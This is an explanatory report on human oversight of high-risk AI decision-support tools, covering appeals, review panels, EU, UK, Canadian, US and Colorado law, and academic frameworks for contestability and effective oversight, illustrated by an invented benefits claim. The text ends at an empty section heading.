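# Human oversight of high-risk AI decision support: appeals, review panels and changes to the system

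## What human oversight of AI decision support consists of

Public agencies, insurers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to advise the people who decide whether a family gets a housing benefit, an insurer pays for an operation, a child protection team opens an investigation, or a defendant waits for trial at home. Human oversight means watching these systems and stepping in when they go wrong. This work is shared among caseworkers who disagree with a score, panels that settle hard cases, officers who hear appeals, and committees that can have the system altered or switched off. Much of the difficulty arises because these people hold different powers. Someone who corrects a mistake for one claimant may be unable to fix its cause, so the same mistake keeps affecting others.

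### Decision support and automated decisions

Decision support is an AI output (a score, a flag, a ranking or a recommendation) that a person should weigh before deciding. In a fully automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone weighing it. The same software can be used for both. A benefits agency uses decision support if it shows a caseworker a score and waits for her decision, but it has automated the decision if it sends a refusal letter to everyone above a certain score.

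In practice, the line between decision support and automated decisions is less firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, classes decision support as partial automation in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them before a person sees the output. The EDPS argues that if the person then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own and to design the oversight accordingly.

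Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Suppose a system flags a claimant for undeclared income, and the caseworker has payslips showing that the flag is wrong. She has the authority to overrule it, but she refuses the claim because she assumes the computer detected something she missed. A high rate of agreement with the system does not by itself prove bias, because a caseworker who checks a correct flag and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who never checks.

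### High-risk uses and the people involved

In everyday use, a decision is high-risk when an error could deprive someone of income, treatment, liberty or a home. The EU's AI Act gives the term a legal meaning. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first applies to AI in products, such as a safety component that needs a third-party check under existing EU product law. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services.

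Benefits fall under essential services because, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, systems that determine whether an authority should grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit may significantly affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights. The Commission explains that a tool that only suggests which official should handle an application is outside this category because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. The Act also exempts a listed system if it is unlikely to do serious harm. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a tool whose output does not materially affect the human decision.

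It would be natural to think that a caseworker's signature takes a tool out of the class. On the draft guidelines it does not. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads them as making intended purpose the only test, with human oversight as something the law demands of high-risk systems and never a way out of the category. (The main duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.)

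Four parties recur throughout this report. The *provider* develops the AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions are shortened from the Act's own, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces. An agency that builds a tool for itself is both provider and deployer. The *reviewer* is the person the deployer assigns to check outputs in individual cases, with power to depart from them. The EDPS calls this person the operator, but in the Act "operator" means a company or public body, such as the provider or the deployer. The *affected person* is the person the decision concerns, a phrase the Act uses without defining it.

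### One claim, from flag to changed tool

In an invented example, a benefits agency has bought a tool from a software company. The tool compares the monthly income on a claim form with payroll records for the same calendar month, flags any mismatch and recommends refusing the claim. Dana, a hospital cleaner, applies for help with her rent. Her employer pays her every four weeks, which makes thirteen paydays a year, so one month has two. She applies in that month and declares her usual pay, but the payroll records show double that amount.

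The tool flags Dana's claim as an "income mismatch". No one at the agency has acted yet, but the provider's engineers wrote the comparison that produced the flag, and an agency manager decided how large a mismatch should trigger one.

**The caseworker** is the reviewer. He can see the flag, the claim form and any documents Dana uploaded, but not the comparison rule or the flags on his colleagues' screens. He can accept the recommendation and refuse the claim, override it and pay, or pass the claim upwards. If he had noticed the two paydays and overridden the flag, Dana would have had her money that week, but the agency would have learned nothing unless he wrote down why. Because two payments could also mean a second job, he is unsure and passes the claim upwards.

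A **panel** of two senior officials decides disputed claims. They can see the whole file and the caseworker's note and ask Dana or her employer for more information, but they can decide only her claim. The EDPS describes two ways of adding a second reviewer. One person can check another's finished decision, or both can judge separately without knowing each other's view, which keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. This panel reads the flag and the note first, so it starts out suspicious of the claim, and it refuses it.

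**The appeal.** Dana can see only a letter that mentions undeclared income. She knows when her paydays fall, but nobody at the agency has asked her. She cannot change the decision herself, but she can send bank statements and demand an answer. An appeal officer who took no part in the refusal and has no access to the tool reads the file with the new evidence and reverses the decision.

Every quarter, an oversight board receives the reversed decisions with the reasons for each. Its members can see that claimants with four-weekly pay appear repeatedly among the reversals, even if they never open Dana's file. This board can suspend the income flag and order a repair, which an advisory board could only recommend.

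The provider's engineers, who can see the code and the logs, rewrite the comparison so that it counts pay by the period worked. An agency manager adds a question about pay frequency to the form. After these changes, the system does not flag the next cleaner who applies in a month with two paydays.

### Correcting the case and correcting the system

Case correction means fixing one decision. System correction means changing whatever produced the error (the model, the data, a threshold, the interface, a procedure or a policy) or withdrawing the system. The appeal officer corrected Dana's case by reversing the refusal. Different people corrected the system later, and they might never have done so.

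A successful appeal may not lead to a change in the tool, for several ordinary reasons. The appeal officer has done his job well, but that job ends with the file in front of him. He may record the reason as "new evidence supplied", which is true but hides the tool's part in the refusal. The reversals may go uncounted. If somebody does count them, the agency still has to pass the finding to the provider, a separate company that may hear about it late or not at all. And once an appeal succeeds, the person who had the strongest motive to complain no longer has one. An agency could fairly reverse every wrong refusal that reaches it for years while the tool kept flagging people who are paid every four weeks.

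When the engineers repair the comparison, they protect new claimants, but everyone whom the agency wrongly refused last spring and who did not appeal remains refused. A full remedy therefore also requires someone to reopen those claims.

The EDPS recommends clear appeal mechanisms and other channels for affected people, whose reports can expose blind spots and show where to recalibrate a model or redesign a workflow. It also wants organisations to tell people what changed as a result. Another method it discusses is sampling, where staff review a selection of finished decisions. Sampling can reveal a pattern that no single caseworker would notice, but the harm may already have happened by then, and a person outside the sample gets no remedy from it. The EDPS warns that human oversight alone cannot fully fix a system with inherent flaws, and that relying on it can lend legitimacy to a tool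 that should never have gone into use.

### The framework of Gaube, Langer and colleagues

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers in Germany, defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity must be deliberate, an organisation has to designate and train people for the role, and a caseworker who merely happens to notice an incorrect flag does not count as oversight. Under this definition, several people, levels and organisations can share the work, and its success is measured by how far it reduces the likelihood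 and severity of harm.

The framework has two main layers. The *task layer* consists of the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they work under. At Dana's agency, these are the assessment of claims, the tool, the caseworkers and the benefit procedures. The *oversight layer* consists of the goals of oversight, the people who carry it out, any technology that helps them (such as a dashboard or an audit log) and the way oversight is organised, including the time people have for it. One person can fill several roles. Dana's caseworker belongs to the task layer when he assesses her claim and to the oversight layer when he doubts the flag.

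Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds.

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs, which the overseer can stop, modify or override before they do harm. The caseworker does this.
- *Systemic oversight* acts on the system or on the people and procedures around it, usually from evidence gathered over many cases. The board does this, and so do the engineers when they watch for drift, a decline in a model's performance as conditions change.
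- *Compliance oversight* enforces regulation and contracts. A compliance officer might find that the income flag breaches benefit law and order its repair.

In each kind people go through the same loop: they monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then monitor the effect. Someone in one kind can also raise a flag to another, as a caseworker would by reporting the odd pattern to the board. That arrow between the kinds is the route by which a corrected case can become a corrected system. (The boundaries are a little untidy. The preprint's definition has compliance officers monitoring in real time, yet its worked examples give them scheduled audits.)

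The preprint's hiring example shows why it matters what each overseer can see. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. The hiring manager gets warnings about transcription errors for a single applicant and can ignore that applicant's score. A technician monitors benchmarks and fairness measures across groups and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness, and they can also stop the scoring and propose a fix. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a working group on hiring that drew a corresponding distinction between individual risks and aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. A manager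 who sees applicants one at a time could assess each of them carefully and still miss a pattern across hundreds.

The radiology example has no separate place for an appeal like Dana's, in which a person demands an answer about her own case. Patients' claims reach the compliance officers as one signal among others. In the seminar report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg takes a wider view. She lists examining an output after someone contests it among the forms of human involvement, but notes that oversight in the AI Act's sense covers only some of those forms. The wider view is more useful for tracing errors to their cause, because in a case like Dana's no one learns of the error before the appeal.

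Gaube and colleagues also set three standards of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before.

*Handover* requires that a person take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can handle. In Dana's case, the tool would have to flag two paydays in one month as outside those limits and pass the claim on without a recommendation. The EDPS gives almost the same example, a welfare system that detects a conflict between income records and declared income, and warns against assuming that the handover will happen. Software may register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built a mechanism for passing the case to a person.

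*Error detection* requires the overseer to notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. This depends on whether the error is visible, the overseer's ability, and whether the available intervention works. Dana's caseworker, for example, had the dates in front of him but misread them.

*Synergy* requires that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The overseer must reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones. A caseworker who overrode every flag would have paid Dana at once, but would also have paid every false claim.

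None of the three determines whether the cause of an error is removed. Caseworkers could reach synergy on claim after claim with a tool that never improved, as long as they caught its mistake each time. The framework covers repair under systemic and compliance oversight, so an organisation that judges its oversight only by how well reviewers handle single outputs can score well without fixing the causes of errors.

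The evidence for the framework is limited. Teams of the preprint's own co-authors filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. Finding such a risk on paper is useful, but it does not establish that an organisation which follows the template will harm fewer people.

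### What the different kinds of evidence can answer

Research on oversight comes in many forms, and most of it bears on only one or two steps of a path like Dana's.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts and official guidance | What must providers and deployers arrange, and what can an affected person demand? | Whether they do it, and whether it works |
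| Theoretical arguments | Which arrangements should work, and why? | Whether they work with real staff |
| Experiments on individual reviewers | Do people catch wrong outputs when the researcher knows the right answer? | How staff behave under a real caseload |
| Trials of panels | Do several people settle a disagreement with the AI better than one? | Whether anyone then repairs the AI |
| Records of overrides | How often do staff depart from a system in daily use? | Whether they were right to |
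| Appeal records | How often does a challenged decision change? | How many wrong decisions nobody challenged |
| Studies of oversight boards | What do boards examine, and what can they make an organisation do? | Whether affected people suffer fewer errors |
| Inquiries and case studies | At what point did a known error fail to reach someone who could fix it? | How common such failures are |
| Design studies | How could an organisation turn case outcomes into changes to the system? | Whether it would keep doing so |

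## What laws and official guidance require

How much human oversight a benefits agency like Dana's must provide depends on where it is. In the EU, it would be subject to the AI Act, which regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate machinery or toys, and to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The UK has its own version of the GDPR. The Canadian and US governments bind their federal agencies through internal directives, while Colorado and California have written rules mainly for businesses. These rules differ even on when a person has to be involved.

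### When a person must review a decision

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them (reprinted in full in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to implement. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

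As worded, the two articles give people the ability to intervene but, apart from a special rule for biometric identification, do not require anyone to check each output before it takes effect.

According to the European Commission, an amending law called the AI Omnibus has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system that was on the market before a cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An awkward side effect is that a company could bring an old scoring tool under the Act by repairing it thoroughly.

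Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a tool stays in the AI Act's high-risk class even when a person makes the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If this reading holds, the Act differs from data protection law, under which the affected person can lose rights when a human makes the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a caseworker genuinely makes the decision, so an organisation can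 avoid these duties by adding a reviewer who does so.

The Court of Justice narrowed that gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank that received the score refused her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, Dana's flag might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always refused flagged claims. (The analogy is imperfect, because SCHUFA's score passed from one company to another and Dana's flag stayed inside one agency.)

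In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal kept the right to human intervention and needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law and permits automated decisions more widely, with stricter terms for sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. California's privacy regulations similarly cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if she can interpret the output, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

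Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. It sorts these systems into four impact levels and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires federal agencies to provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

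The test in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is whether a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The attorney general may clarify this test through rules. In the notice for the hearing on his August draft, he asked the public which of two thresholds to adopt, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). A revised draft of 6 October, which Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) summarises, presumes material influence when the decision-maker saw an output about the individual and decided in line with it. A business can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence. Careful human review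 can therefore keep a decision outside the law's scope here too, but the business must produce evidence that the review was careful.

### How anyone would check that oversight works

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define how effective it must be. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test whether oversight is effective.

An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been told about automation bias and trained on the system's limits, and that there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an organisation could tick every item while its staff missed most errors. Dana's caseworker might have passed such an audit on the morning he misread her payslips. The list could also grow without end, since an auditor might reasonably ask about overseers' skills, their shift lengths or how often to repeat the audit.

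The alternative is to measure performance. Overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and chose the right decisions to override. An organisation could also compare several interfaces or work arrangements. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies need people trained in experimental methods, that a result from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and moving to a performance test where the answers are unclear.

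Some requirements are hard to check with either method. Testers can count a missed error only if they know the right answer, and fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation comes up with its justification afterwards. European and international bodies were still drafting standards when they wrote. Their paper is a short position statement without data, so the combined approach is still an untested suggestion.

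### What the affected person can demand

The AI Act imposes duties on providers but gives Dana no right to a new decision. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone can report a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Dana could learn that a tool had flagged her and report a suspected breach, but to get her rent money she would depend on whatever appeal benefit law provides.

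If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, Dana could also contest the decision itself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. In a case like Dana's, such an explanation could reveal the calendar-month comparison and so the cause of the error.

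California normally lets consumers opt out of automated technology for a significant decision, but a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. Colorado's new law has no opt-out, as Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out, and relies on correction and review.

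Colorado describes the review in more detail than the other texts. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) record that Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask the deployer for "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly defines this as review by someone who

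- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision,
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- has training in conducting the review,
- does not default to the system's output, and
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it.

Dana can also ask the deployer to correct inaccurate personal data, but this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Her payroll records were accurate and the error was in the comparison, so the right would not have helped her, although a reviewer who read her bank statements could have.

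The deployer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the duty depends heavily on how the final rules define that phrase. According to Mondaq, the factors in the October draft are the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of the available evidence, the deployer's size, the cost, and the availability of reviewers. The draft presumes that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care, unless the deployer shows that review is impossible or could not change the result. It would also give deployers 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 to finish the review, protect reviewers from pressure and retaliation, and forbid the use of automated decision tools to conduct the review.

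The August draft would have required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome "with specificity", according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). The October draft drops that separate requirement. Deployers must still describe the tool's role accurately, but a refused applicant may find it harder to work out what to challenge.

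The law also covers fewer decisions than its list of subjects suggests. The list includes public benefits, insurance and health care, but the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's account of the Department of Law's cover letter to the October draft. The Act itself treats insurers subject to Colorado's existing insurance-algorithm law as compliant. It also largely exempts the health-care providers and health plans that federal privacy law covers (separate health-insurance rules govern many of their decisions). A benefits office in Denver would therefore owe Dana nothing under this Act, while a private landlord who rejected her because of a tenant score would have to deal with her request.

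Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must normally allow 60 days to cure a violation if he thinks a cure is possible. The bill gives his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the department needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. From 2028 he must report how many actions he has brought and how many cure periods he has offered. The Act does not require anyone to report how many people asked for a review or how often a reviewer changed the outcome.

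A lawsuit may delay enforcement of the narrower law that replaced Colorado's 2024 AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 Act in federal court, and the judge approved a joint motion that pauses enforcement of the Act and any law replacing it. The attorney general may not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The case was still pending in autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026).

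The rules were not final at the public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve more months or a grace period. He objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. If the state preferred to stagger the dates, he wanted the highest-impact duties, such as human review, to come first. The consumer group EPIC testified at the hearing and, with two other groups, pressed for stronger rules.

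Canada's directive requires departments to tell people what recourse they have against a decision. M-25-21 requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An affected person can learn little from either text about what the reviewer must do.

### Second reviewers and boards

The AI Act requires a second reviewer in one situation. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system (face recognition in a crowd, for instance) until at least two competent and trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Either reviewer can block a false match, but the rule doesn't address matches that the system missed. If two checks would be disproportionate, national or EU law can also waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where such systems are especially likely to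 be used.

Requirements for boards and outside experts appear mainly in the government directives. M-25-21 requires large US agencies to set up AI governance boards of senior officials. These boards coordinate the agency's use of AI but are not required to review individual cases. Canada's directive requires peer review by experts before departments launch systems at the higher impact levels. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Colorado's Act requires a board or a second reviewer.

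The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, advises EU institutions to have more than one person independently check any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Institutions should have a written escalation procedure for cases where reviewers disagree with each other, or where one of them disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. The procedure should include a tie-breaker, with senior management as the last resort. Institutions should also record how often their reviewers agree.

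The checklist builds on the EDPS's 2025 TechDispatch, which describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for oversight that assumes human error and bias from the start. His proposal includes term limits or rotation for people in supervisory roles, decisions by several people or bodies, and a right to challenge the institution in court. The TechDispatch also recommends public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use. All of this is advice, and the EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance.

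### Duties to learn from challenges

Laws differ greatly in how firmly they require an organisation to investigate why the system got it wrong when someone reverses a decision.

Colorado has moved away from duties of this kind. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 2026 law replaced the risk-management and impact-assessment duties of the 2024 Act with notices and individual rights. The remaining duties concerning the system are mostly paperwork. Developers must tell deployers about known limitations and material updates, and both must keep records for three years. These records may include version numbers and logs of changes, which would help an investigator reconstruct what happened. But the 2026 law does not require anyone to report a reversed decision to the developer or to change the tool after one.

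Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even in normal use, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority (Article 26). The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data from deployers (Article 72). It must also investigate serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and report them, normally within 15 days (Article 73). If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must repair, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20). Before first use, public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight and complaint arrangements (Article 27).

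M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems, consider feedback from users and the public, and stop using any system that does not meet its minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes for unintended results. Each is a government's order to its own departments, so it is harder for an outsider to enforce than a statute.

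The EDPS checklist most directly links a single error to a repair. After a failure, staff should run a root-cause analysis. They should also record and analyse every override, and use reports from affected people to retrain or update the system. Operators who suspect a general fault should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should stay out of use until it is fixed. An agency that followed this advice would treat a run of successful overrides as a sign that the system may be faulty.

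| Text | Must a person review? | Can the affected person appeal? | Second reviewer or board? | Must the organisation learn from challenges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployer must assign capable overseers, but not to every decision | No; explanation and complaint to an authority | Two people for remote biometric matches, with exceptions | Monitoring, incident reports and corrective action, though an appeal alone triggers none of them |
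| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, after a solely automated decision on the contract or consent ground | Yes, in the same cases | No | No specific duty |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On request, if no person was meaningfully involved | Yes, in the same cases | No | No specific duty |
| Canada's directive | Yes, at the two highest impact levels | Department must tell people what recourse exists | Expert peer review at higher levels | Must monitor outcomes |
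| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight of high-impact AI | Yes, where appropriate | Governance boards in large agencies | Must monitor and take account of feedback |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | On request, after an adverse outcome | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No | No; record-keeping only |
| California's regulations | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Yes, in the same case | No | No specific duty after an appeal |
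| EDPS checklist (advice) | Yes | Should be available | Several independent reviewers for high-impact decisions | Root-cause analysis, with feedback built into updates |

The laws in Colorado and the UK, and Article 22 of the GDPR, are broadly definite about reconsidering cases but vague about changing systems. Colorado's draft rules give the reviewer a deadline but include no matching duty to look for the cause of a wrong decision. The Canadian and US directives are fairly loose about both kinds of duty.

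The AI Act, by contrast, can force a provider to repair or recall a system, but it leaves the individual decision to other laws. The provider must act on a breach of the Act or a serious incident, and the deployer must act on a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The weakness is that an upheld appeal is none of these in itself. If Dana's agency found that its tool was refusing one ethnic group far more often than others, it would probably have to report this. A few scattered reversals among people paid every four weeks would be a harder case. Even if someone at the agency traced them to a common cause, the agency would still have to judge whether that cause was serious enough to report.

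## Arguments about how oversight should be designed

Whether anyone at Dana's agency notices a few scattered reversals depends on how it arranges oversight. Scholars disagree about what oversight should rely on. Some want people to be able to challenge systems from the design stage onwards. Others focus on the individual reviewer, and still others doubt that reviewers can do the job and look to institutions instead.

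### Contestability by design

A contestable AI system is one that people can challenge and change, both after a decision and while developers are still building it. The idea began with Hirsch and colleagues (2017), who wrote about machine learning in mental health care and described people challenging a prediction before anyone acts on it. Almada (2019) extended the idea to the people a decision affects and to the development stage. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combines these two accounts.

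1. Models make mistakes and will go on making them, and a mistake can cost the person concerned a great deal.
2. Developers settle much of the outcome before any case arrives, when they choose the data and decide how to represent people in it.
3. Someone who can object only to a finished decision comes too late to influence those choices.
4. Affected people should therefore be able to object during development as well as afterwards.

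Dana's case fits the second premise well. The engineers chose to compare pay by calendar month long before she applied, and a hospital cleaner involved in that decision could have told them what was wrong with it.

From a review of 19 papers, Alfrink and colleagues derive five features that a contestable system should have.

- *Built-in safeguards* limit what the system can do alone. A deployer could, for example, run each decision through a second automated system that an outside body controls, and send any disagreement to a person.
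- *Interactive control* lets staff correct or override an output. Where they can't, they or the affected person may be able to add context to the data behind it.
- *Explanations* tell the affected person that a decision exists, how to contest it, how the organisation reached it and why the organisation thinks it a good one. Staff also need records of the model, inputs and rules at the time, so that they can reproduce the decision.
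- *Human review on request* gives the person an exchange of arguments with someone who has authority to change the result.
- *Tools for scrutiny*, such as documentation and performance figures, let outsiders judge the system as a whole, apart from any single case.

The six practices concern how an organisation develops and runs the system.

- *Early safeguards*: before development starts, the organisation assesses likely harms, decides who may contest what, and makes contestability a condition of accepting the system.
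- *Agonistic development* ("agonistic" means built around open disagreement): affected people or their representatives argue with developers about data and modelling, and keep doing so after the first consultation.
- *Quality assurance during development*: developers test for bias and collect feedback while they still have time to act on it.
- *Quality assurance after deployment*: staff monitor results for individuals and groups, and treat corrections and appeals as evidence about the whole decision process.
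- *Risk mitigation*: the organisation teaches staff and affected people how the system works and where it fails.
- *Third-party oversight*: regulators or civil society groups inspect the system, including confidential material that the public can't see.

Quality assurance after deployment is the only practice that directly uses corrections to individual cases to correct the system. The other practices mostly try to prevent errors or help someone find them.

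A sceptic could say that this lets careless developers release a poor system, point to the appeals desk and leave the people it harms to do the quality control. Alfrink and colleagues recognise the danger. They reply that a dispute should oblige the organisation to account for every decision that led up to it, which is possible only if the organisation has kept traceable records. That shifts the work of explaining onto the organisation, but Dana still has to start the dispute. They also warn that a one-off consultation can turn into "participation theater", and that unequal power may limit how far participants can change the developers' choices. The framework was untested when they published it, and many of the papers it draws on also describe untested measures.

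Another design choice is how precisely to specify the procedure for objecting. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They sort procedures into four basic types, according to whether each relies more on detailed rules or open standards and whether a substantive right backs it.

Each choice has a drawback, as the laws in the previous section help show. The GDPR's right to contest is close to an open standard. A company can fit the procedure to its business, but a customer can't predict what she will get. Colorado's draft deadlines of 10 and 45 days are rules, so she would know when to expect an answer, but a company could meet both deadlines with a poor review. Legislators can agree more easily on procedure alone, because they don't have to define a correct decision. But Dana could then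 get a prompt, courteous hearing and still lose if the law didn't specify whether a second payday in one month counts as extra income. A substantive right would settle that point in advance, but it would require a political argument about where to draw the line.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and concluded that most of them wrongly assume that a person will notice bad outputs and leave good ones alone. According to the research he cites, people follow wrong advice, override correct advice and judge the accuracy of predictions badly (the next section describes experiments of this kind). If that is true, requiring a reviewer leaves most of the errors in place. The requirement also does harm, because it lets an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to the person in charge of it.

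In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform their experts, and then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes Green's proposal to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a system, a public body would have to write a report justifying it, including evidence that the proposed oversight works. If no such evidence existed, the body would have to run experiments with people and the algorithm together.

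The premise about human ability may be too pessimistic. Sterz and colleagues point to operators who did catch automated errors, and to designs that help. In one design, the software offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, and a person chooses from the list. On some tasks this makes the joint decision more accurate. Green's proposal still mostly holds, because if oversight works only under some designs, an agency has more reason to show that its own design works.

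It is less clear whether institutional review avoids the problem that Green finds in individual review. The officials who read the report are also human, and an agency that has already paid for a tool has a motive to interpret the results favorably. But the officials have some advantages over a caseworker, because they can take weeks to decide and they see measured error rates rather than a single file.

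Those rates are reliable only if the benchmark behind them is sound. Laux accepts Green's test when it is applied to safety, where people can agree that deaths and injuries are bad and can count them. He is more doubtful about fairness and fundamental rights, because the testers must first agree on what counts as a good outcome. A written justification could then create what he calls "illusions of normative certainty".

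A trial can also miss rare errors. Suppose that one claimant in 20 has four-weekly pay and that claims arrive evenly through the year. One month in 12 contains two paydays, so the tool would wrongly flag about one claim in 240, as it did Dana's. A trial of 200 claims would have a 43 per cent chance of including no such claim, yet an agency with 48,000 claims a year would wrongly flag about 200 people. A review before adoption could stop a tool that fails often, but the agency would still need appeals to learn about a fault like this one.

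### What a reviewer would need

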